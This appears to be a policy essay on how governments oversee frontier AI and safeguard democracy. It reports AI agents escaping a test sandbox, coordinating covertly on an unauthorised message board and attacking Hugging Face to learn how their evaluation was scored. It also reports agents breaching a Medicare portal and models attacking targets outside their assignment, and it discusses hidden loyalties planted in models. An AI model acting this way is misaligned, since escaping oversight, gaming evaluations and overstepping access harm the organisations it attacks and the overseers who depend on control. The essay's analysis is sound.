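The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document them, and developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

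Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests frontier models but has no legal power to demand access to them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and also relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a normal deadline of 72 hours when it takes effect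 on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

### British tests of GPT-6 Astra

The British institute produced some of the best official evidence about how dangerous new models are. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in a simulated environment, with the company's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

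The testers needed a realistic simulation to reveal this behaviour, which a list of exam questions would have missed. They also needed the skill to recognise an attack that was not part of the task, and Winter and Bullock expect an office to gain this kind of expertise through practice. The model was tested in a simulation and without its normal safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often the public version would do the same.

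The institute published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began to release Astra. OpenAI may well have seen the findings earlier, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. But the institute could not have delayed the release. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a bill covering AI in general.

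Even a government with legal powers may struggle to obtain a model. The American government restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Claude Mythos abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency could test it only after months of negotiation, according to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but they will be of little use for models it cannot obtain.

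### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

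Private organisations also provided much of the explanation of the attack. OpenAI, the AI safety group Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, all published reports on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

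METR could not have reconstructed this without records of what the agents wrote and did. A company that shares such records voluntarily can decide which ones to share and when to stop. A government investigator would need a legal right to the records and staff who could make sense of 70,000 messages between agents.

California's reporting law, SB 53, was already in force, but the attack may not have met its definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if the model subverts the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether agents that secretly exchanged messages and attacked a company met the second test. An agent that broke into a website and hurt nobody would probably not qualify.

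Anthropic's announcement on 30 July showed that such events could go unreported for months. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI began searching its old records for similar cases and found one involving the Australian government.

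### Ninety-two days in Australia

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a health agency. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

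| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to word reaching the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email during a routine check the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute, but it and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

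A law requiring OpenAI to report within 72 hours of its internal record would have cut the 29-day delay to three days, but the prime minister would still have learned of the breach 66 days after it happened. Most of the delay came before the company had recorded the breach, so a reporting duty needs to come with a duty to monitor what agents do. The nine days within government would have been the easiest to shorten, because that mainly required an agreed contact and a rule about whom to tell.

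At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the government might not have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then the company knew of at least five affected Australian government sites and had informed more than 100 organisations. Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI would notify affected parties at once, even with partial information, and would support mandatory reporting. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

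Parliament did better at finding out what the government had done. After a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

On 10 November the government announced plans for a regulator with power to penalise frontier AI companies, which would have to control security at every stage of development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an internal review. All of this still needs legislation. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not said which companies the rules would cover, when they would start or how officials may use the information in incident reports. A company will be less frank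 if it thinks its report could become evidence against it, and the review raised the possibility of a new criminal offence for developers who fail to prevent harm.

Staffing may be a bigger problem than the wording of the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan included people to do the testing. The government has withheld the full review, apparently on national security grounds, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it knows who will do that work.

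Australia's experience only partly supports the capacity argument. Its existing institute did not help it learn of the breach, but the breach, though minor, gave ministers a reason to build more capacity. The country was lucky that this first incident did so little damage.

### The Commission's information requests

The EU's AI Office used its new powers within a month of receiving them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Most of the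 early requests were therefore about transparency and copyright, not dangerous agents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the office documents about the break-ins. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, asking among other things whether they ran their models in environments the models couldn't escape. The power to make formal requests is an advantage over the British arrangement, in which an institute that gets an incomplete answer can only ask again.

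It is less clear whether the AI Act covers a model still in development, a doubt raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say its rules do not apply to research, testing or development. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Under that interpretation, the Commission could punish a company for an escape but might struggle to inspect a badly secured test beforehand.

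Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes another legal route. People familiar with the matter said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, and they expected it to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. In early December, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

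The AI Office had about 125 staff in October for this and all its other work, which Benifei thinks is far too few. It oversees companies that needed months to find some of these incidents in their own records.

The European timetable supports the claim that such powers take years to build. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later, 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. However, much of that time went to political negotiation and a grace period for companies. A government in a hurry could shorten both, but it would still have to recruit and train staff.

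### Voluntary promises

Companies can act faster than legislators. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But voluntary restraint is easier to abandon. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

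The change is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. The change also means the promise no longer applies when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. A law that bound every developer in its jurisdiction would remove some of this temptation for them.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This could shorten delays like the longest one in the Australian case, because an evaluator with access to the right records might notice a break-in before the company did. The evaluators' usefulness will depend on what they are allowed to see, whether they can tell a government what they find, and what happens if the company asks them to leave. Unless these terms are set in law, a regulator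 will have nothing to enforce.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It is too recent for anyone to know whether it will have any effect, but it might, because journalists and employees can hold the companies to their public promises.

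### Washington against the states

While companies made these promises, the Trump administration tried to stop states from imposing binding duties. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the proposal back.

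In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium would have favoured the industry. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can override some state AI laws.

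None of these measures was a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can erase state law alone. The measures may still have had an effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it but before any court had ruled. The suits may not have been the only reason. EPIC said the new version, which mainly requires companies to give notice, removed many important safety and testing duties.

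Some members of Congress have tried to write a federal law instead. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are largely the subjects of California's SB 53.

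In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has since proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. But Trump could veto the bill, and his administration has so far opposed most binding rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December.

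The technology industry has a reasonable argument for one national rule. Companies would not have to reconcile conflicting duties, and one well-staffed federal office might understand incident reports better than several small state offices. But this supports replacing the state offices with a better federal one. If Congress overrode state laws without creating a federal office, the country would lose the little experience with frontier AI that its regulators have begun to gain.

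### Security incidents and democratic harms

Nearly all of these cases are about safety and computer security. They show how hard it is for governments to learn what happens inside AI companies, which would also be a problem if someone gave a model a hidden loyalty or made it favour one party. But they don't show whether any of these offices could detect such a loyalty or bias. They also don't show whether a regulator would stand up to its own government, because every investigation was of a company, and Australian ministers had no reason to protect OpenAI.

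Some of the laws would not cover such problems. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that quietly pushed millions of voters towards one candidate would cause neither. The AI Act is broader, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

The rules that most directly address threats to democracy have had the least chance to work. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for deciding who gets public benefits and systems intended to influence elections. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for those uses to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Colorado's original law would have covered AI decisions about essential government services, but the state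 replaced it before it took effect. The closest thing to a test of a democratic safeguard was Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over surveillance, which the courts had to decide rather than an AI office.

| Body | Power | Case | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand information, evaluate and restrict models, impose fines | Break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents | Both companies replied, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings |
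| UK AI Security Institute | Test models that companies agree to share | GPT-6 Astra | Found unrequested attacks in simulation, with no power to delay the release |
| METR and Redwood Research | None in law | Attack on Hugging Face | Published independent accounts of the agents' behaviour |
| Australian government | No dedicated AI safety law | Medicare portal breach | Received notice 83 days after the breach and proposed a regulator |
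| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receive reports of critical safety incidents | Attack on Hugging Face | Unclear whether the attack met the legal definition |
| White House | Sue states, withhold some funds, negotiate promises from companies | State AI laws and the September accord | Utah's bill failed and six companies signed, but no statute overrode state law |

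## Safeguards matched to each threat

The five threats to democracy require different safeguards than accidents and hacking do. Many of these safeguards need only ordinary legislation and could start before AGI arrives. The main difficulty is usually finding someone who will enforce them against the government.

### Keeping people in charge of public decisions

A legislature can reserve some decisions for people by law. Lazar and Cuéllar would let AI agents explain a bill or help a divided group see what it agrees on, but not stand in for citizens who would otherwise be left out, set the public's agenda or make its collective decisions. People who lose a vote can reasonably accept the result only if they can see how it was reached, and a neural network is too complex for them to see this even when its developer publishes it. In the city that divides its budget between food hygiene and road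 repair, an AI system could estimate what each option would achieve, but the council would have to choose.

Officials can evade such a rule by approving whatever the machine recommends. European data protection law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied that law to Schufa, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. It ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Courts can therefore consider how people use a recommendation, not just who formally made the decision.

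Review also needs money, though less than the number of decisions suggests. If a flaw affects one decision in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. If reviewers notice the flaw only half the time, they need a sample of 6,000. These figures are almost the same whether the system makes 100,000 decisions or 10 million. A legislature could pay for the reviewers in the same law that pays for the system, and give someone outside the agency the power to suspend the system. That power matters because a government can know what is wrong with a system and keep using it, as Australia's did with Robodebt. Sampling will still miss rare errors and any mistake the reviewers would have made themselves.

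Legislatures and courts need their own technical staff, or they will have to accept an agency's account of its software. The US Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995 to save money, so such an office is easy to lose. American judges can already appoint their own experts, though they rarely do.

Automation can also leave a victim with nobody to sue. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he couldn't sue it under the same law, which applies only to a "person". The staff who believed the note didn't harm him deliberately, and the state may be immune.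 O'Keefe and colleagues would keep AI systems out of such posts unless the systems had demonstrated that they rigorously follow the law. A legislature could also let victims sue the agency directly, which would help people harmed by much simpler software too.

### Income and rights that outlast bargaining power

If AGI takes over most work, citizens could replace some of their lost wages by owning part of what it earns. Alaska has done something similar with oil. A 1976 constitutional amendment created a fund whose principal the legislature can't spend, and residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. But the amendment didn't protect the dividend. In 2016 the governor, facing a deficit, vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. An AI fund would need constitutional protection for the payments as well as the principal.

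The fund would also have to be enormous. To pay 200 million adults $10,000 a year from a fund that distributes 4% of its value, a government would need $50 trillion, more than twenty times the size of Norway's oil fund. The government would have to start saving long before wages fell, or take large stakes in AI companies while they were still cheap. If AGI never arrived, the public would still own the investments.

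A state-controlled fund also puts more wealth under a ruler's control. People could hold the shares directly, but they might sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many poor people sold theirs for very little to buyers who became extremely rich. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would leave people with an asset they couldn't use in an emergency.

Entrenched political rights address the loss of leverage more directly, because they don't depend on anyone's income. The US Constitution has barred poll taxes in federal elections since 1964, and Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. Other countries could add similar guarantees now, such as a right to vote that never depends on work, property or tax. A ruler who wanted to exclude people would have to break the constitution openly, which would give citizens and officials a clear moment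 to resist. These guarantees fail if the ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation, so countries also need the safeguards against a coup.

### Putting the cost back into surveillance

To get a warrant, the state must name a person or place to search and give a judge a reason. This restores some of the effort that AI removes from surveillance. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone location records. But agencies can buy similar data from commercial brokers. The House of Representatives voted to close this gap in 2024, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

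A warrant rule suited to AGI would have to cover the analysis of data as well as its collection. A city may already hold millions of hours of lawfully recorded camera footage that nobody has time to watch, and an AI system could search it all for one person's face. Lazar and Cuéllar think the risk is clear enough that democracies should strengthen their protections against surveillance now. The rule would still fail if judges approved searches in bulk, or in secret with nobody arguing against them.

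Purpose limits restrict how the state can use data that it has a good reason to hold. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore's government told people that it would use data from its contact-tracing app only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data, and parliament then restricted police use of it to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. Germany's motorway toll statute included a limit from the start. It forbids using toll data for anything except tolling, even criminal investigations. A later parliament could repeal the limit, but it would have to do so in public.

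Privacy-preserving techniques can make some misuse impossible, not just illegal. In 2010 the FBI collected records of about 150,000 phones to find any that had been near several of the bank robberies it was investigating. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later designed an alternative in which phone companies would encrypt their lists, several agencies would process them jointly, and investigators would learn only which phones appeared on every list. The method needs no AGI and would have hidden almost all of the phones' records from investigators. A judge would still have to approve each search, because the method could equally be used to identify people who had attended three protests.

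### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems no longer has to worry about people refusing orders. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require AI agents in government to be "law-following". These agents would serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The researchers call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its user into trouble.

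The threat of prison can't deter an AI agent, and the person who ordered it to break the law may escape punishment through immunity or a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want to prevent such crimes by testing agents before the government uses them, starting with the army, police, intelligence services and prisons. Agents that passed could refuse to deal with agents that hadn't. Congress could also require government AI to run only on chips that block uncertified agents.

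Law-following AI depends on systems understanding the law, and they have improved quickly at that. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. But an agent may know that an order is illegal and still carry it out, especially if someone has retrained it to obey. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal foundations and technical feasibility.

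Law is a more legitimate constraint on the government's AI agents than a developer's own values, because elected legislators made it and courts can settle disputes about it. Law-following agents work best as a safeguard against a sudden, plainly illegal seizure of power. They would do little against autocratic legalism, in which each step is formally legal.

A model might pass every test and still have a hidden loyalty. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the model's internal workings, training data and the history of changes to the training code. A developer should also divide the work among teams so that nobody controls every stage, and record a digital fingerprint of the finished model to reveal later tampering. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty inserted during training, so the auditors need the earlier records. Companies could start now by asking independent teams to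 try to plant loyalties in current models. The controls have to bind senior executives too, because they are most able to demand an exception.

Forethought's proposal for sharing access to the best systems treats each kind of ability differently.

| Ability | Who should have access, in Forethought's proposal |
|---|---|
| Strategy | The public in most cases, otherwise company staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
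| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Military | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |

A legislature could start by buying its own access to frontier models, which could give legislators advice as good as the president's. But a president might later use an emergency to classify the best models.

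Buying AI systems from several suppliers is safer than relying on one only if no single supplier's systems could carry out a coup while the others did nothing. If each of three suppliers independently has a 5% chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three do is about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does is 14%. With a single supplier, both chances are 5%. Forethought accordingly wants military orders to pass through several officials, so that no individual can direct enough AI systems to seize power.

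Contracts can also limit how a government uses a supplier's models, and neither side can change a contract alone. But the Department of Defense's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government can punish a company for insisting on such limits.

### What developers tell their models about power

AI developers have begun to write their own rules about power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have traditionally needed. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people are gaining it through a fair process and acting openly, and whether courts, elections and the press can still check it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution's comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful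 protesters. Claude should refuse to help people gain power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

OpenAI relies more on specific prohibitions. The "red-line principles" in its *Model Spec* (2025) rule out using its models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic processes. These are commitments by the company, not a general test of legitimacy for the model to apply to each request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains this restraint by saying that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of society's good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

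Anthropic's approach could stop an abuse that nobody had thought to list, but it gives a private company great influence over what counts as legitimate. OpenAI's approach is easier to predict, though a would-be autocrat could split his plan into requests that each avoid the prohibited uses. Either company can rewrite its document. An article in Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" for this reason, since a real constitution protects people by limiting their ruler's power.

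The rules also have gaps. Anthropic's constitution covers its main general-purpose models but not every specialised one, and an army might well want a specialised model. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* finds it extremely unclear how Claude should behave when the people in charge of it are illegitimate, for example because they stole the model. A government could require public rules and independent tests for every model it buys, including specialised ones.

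### Knowing who is speaking, and for whom

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard against political manipulation to introduce. Since 2019 California has banned using a bot to influence a vote while concealing that it is a bot. But a label may not make a message less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by AI, and telling participants that AI wrote them did not measurably reduce the messages' effect on their opinions.

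The widower whose companion chatbot starts to criticise the government needs to know that the company's new owner has changed the chatbot's instructions. He already knows that it is a machine. Lazar and Cuéllar want strict transparency rules for providers of AI companions, and would make them prove that their products don't manipulate people. OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover a campaign's chatbot that another company builds on an OpenAI model, and outsiders would need access to the instructions to check whether OpenAI is keeping it.

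Proof of personhood would make artificial crowds more expensive. In a 2024 proposal by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, a trusted body checks that someone is a real person and issues them one digital credential, which they can use to open accounts under pseudonyms. Website operators can verify that each account holder is a person with no other account on their site, but can't identify that person or link their pseudonyms across sites. The student who sent 7.7 million comments on net neutrality would have needed 7.7 million credentials. At $10 each, they would have cost him $77 million.

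People could still sell or lend their credentials, or use them to post text written by an AI. A government that issued the credentials might deny them to its opponents or secretly record who used them. Several independent issuers would reduce these risks but make it easier for one person to collect more than one credential.

People could also have AI agents of their own. Lazar and Cuéllar describe agents that would filter a person's news purely in her own interest, and "shields" that would hide her digital traces from companies and warn her if a companion seemed to be manipulating her. "Advocates" would help her assert her rights, or represent a community group too small to attend every hearing. Basic versions are possible with current models. An agent would be of little use, though, if it secretly served the platform that supplied it. One remedy is a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation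 of a lawyer or trustee to put the client first. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots already meet the usual conditions for imposing one.

### Making democracy work better

Defences against each threat don't make government more responsive to citizens, but some researchers are testing whether AI can help do so. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which helps small groups find common ground. Each member writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule uses those predictions to pick a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system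 revises it.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together, which did not happen when they only read one another's opinions. But the human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals, and the machine doesn't check facts. Whoever runs it could also bias the drafts, so a public body using it would need to publish the opinions, drafts and rankings for others to examine. Lazar and Cuéllar would add that people learn to take one another's interests into account partly by talking directly, which exchanging written opinions through a machine can't fully replace.

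AI can also help people vote on more than one issue at a time, but the voting rule matters as much as the technology. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes how residents of the Swiss city of Aarau decided how to spend part of a budget. Aarau's rule gives each voter an equal share of the money and funds a project when its supporters can cover the cost from their shares. If 60 of 100 voters want sports grounds and 40 want gardens, all the money can go to sports grounds under a simple count, while Aarau's rule leaves two-fifths for gardens. Pournaras and colleagues report that fairer methods like this fund more projects, represent more voters and reduce the effect of bias when people use AI to help them vote.

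Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen people to hear evidence and make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, when it chaired the EU's Council of Ministers, and its 60 members produced messages for European leaders. Assemblies on other subjects suggest that the government's response matters more than the quality of the discussion. Ireland's assembly recommended a more liberal abortion law, and the government called a referendum, which passed in 2018 with 66% of the vote. France's president promised to pass on the proposals of a 2020 climate assembly "without a filter", but the government then weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly on AI would have more influence if a law required ministers to answer each recommendation by a fixed date.

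California has gone further by keeping a standing programme. The state launched Engaged California in February 2025 to hold structured online discussions with residents, beginning with people affected by the Los Angeles wildfires. A law has since made the programme permanent, so a future governor can't simply let it lapse, although the legislature could cut its funding. It is not yet clear whether officials will use it for questions whose answers they might dislike.

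A publicly owned AI developer would give governments and citizens an alternative to private companies. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a public model called Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. A benefits agency could run such a model on its own computers, and anyone could look for bias in it. Apertus was much less capable than the best commercial models, and keeping up with them would cost far more than most governments spend on research. But routine public services may not need the most capable model. A larger danger is that the government would control the public developer as a chief executive controls a private one. The developer would need independent management and outside audits, and agencies would need to be free to buy from other suppliers.

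### Who decides what is unlawful

An AI system that is allowed to refuse orders could stop a would-be autocrat, but it could also stop an elected government from keeping its promises. For example, a law might let a housing agency change its eviction rules "in an emergency". A newly elected president declares a recession an emergency and orders the agency's AI agents to stop evicting tenants who can't pay. The opposition says "emergency" means fires and floods. A later president uses the same wording to order the eviction of tenants who organise protests. Most people would want the agents to refuse the later order, but many would be angry if they refused the earlier one.

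The agents could rely on their own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that they might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions and apply them in every case at once. Developers would also have to choose how the agents interpret a statute. Agents that follow the ordinary meaning of "emergency" may well exclude a recession, while agents that look for the law's purpose may include it. Human judges disagree about these methods, and the developers' choice would decide many cases in advance.

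O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have agents predict how a court would rule. That ties the agents' behaviour to a human authority, though courts never rule on many of the rules that bind a president. The prediction would also have to ignore some facts. For example, an agent's ability to hide the evidence or persuade the president to issue a pardon shouldn't lead it to conclude that an eviction is legal.

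American presidents can already issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If the agents had to accept those interpretations, they would offer no protection against the president. If a statute required the agents to ignore them, the president might argue that it violated the Constitution. Having a court interpret the law instead avoids the president's conflict of interest, but a single judge could then change the behaviour of every agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a panel of judges drawn at random from different districts.

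No method will avoid all mistakes, so someone also has to decide how sure an agent must be before it refuses an order. If 20 of 1,000 disputed orders are unlawful, a cautious agent that refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 5% of the lawful ones would block 18 unlawful orders and 49 lawful ones. An agent that needs stronger evidence might refuse 60% of the unlawful orders and 0.5% of the lawful ones, blocking 12 unlawful orders and about five lawful ones.

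The standard for refusing an order could depend on whether anyone can undo it. If agents wrongly carry out a pause in evictions, a court can end it a month later. If they arrest the members of parliament, there may be no institution left to correct the mistake. Agents could therefore refuse orders against courts, elections or legislatures even when they are fairly unsure whether the orders are illegal, and refuse to carry out ordinary policies only when those are obviously illegal.

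A refusal also doesn't have to be final. The agency could pass the order to human officials, who would carry it out under their own names while a court considered it. A government with a reasonable case would probably find people willing to carry it out, but a would-be autocrat would again need human accomplices. This works only if the agency still has enough trained staff to act without its AI. It also fails if one loyal official can override every refusal, so overrides should require several officials to agree, including some whom the president can't dismiss.

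## The objection that preparation comes too early

Someone who says governments should wait to prepare for AGI may think that AGI is far off, that its effects will spread slowly even if it arrives soon, that nobody yet knows what to regulate, or that early rules do lasting harm. A person can believe one of these claims and reject the others. Dean Ball, the main writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that superintelligence would probably arrive in five to ten years, or a little later. Nevertheless, he considers most proposals for regulating AI premature.

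### How far off AGI is

Recent forecasts of AGI differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters are answering different questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has separate questions about a weaker and a stronger system.

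| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system holds a convincing typed conversation, does well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
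| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system passes a two-hour conversation test with hostile judges, assembles a model car, and does well on exams and programming problems | October 2032 |

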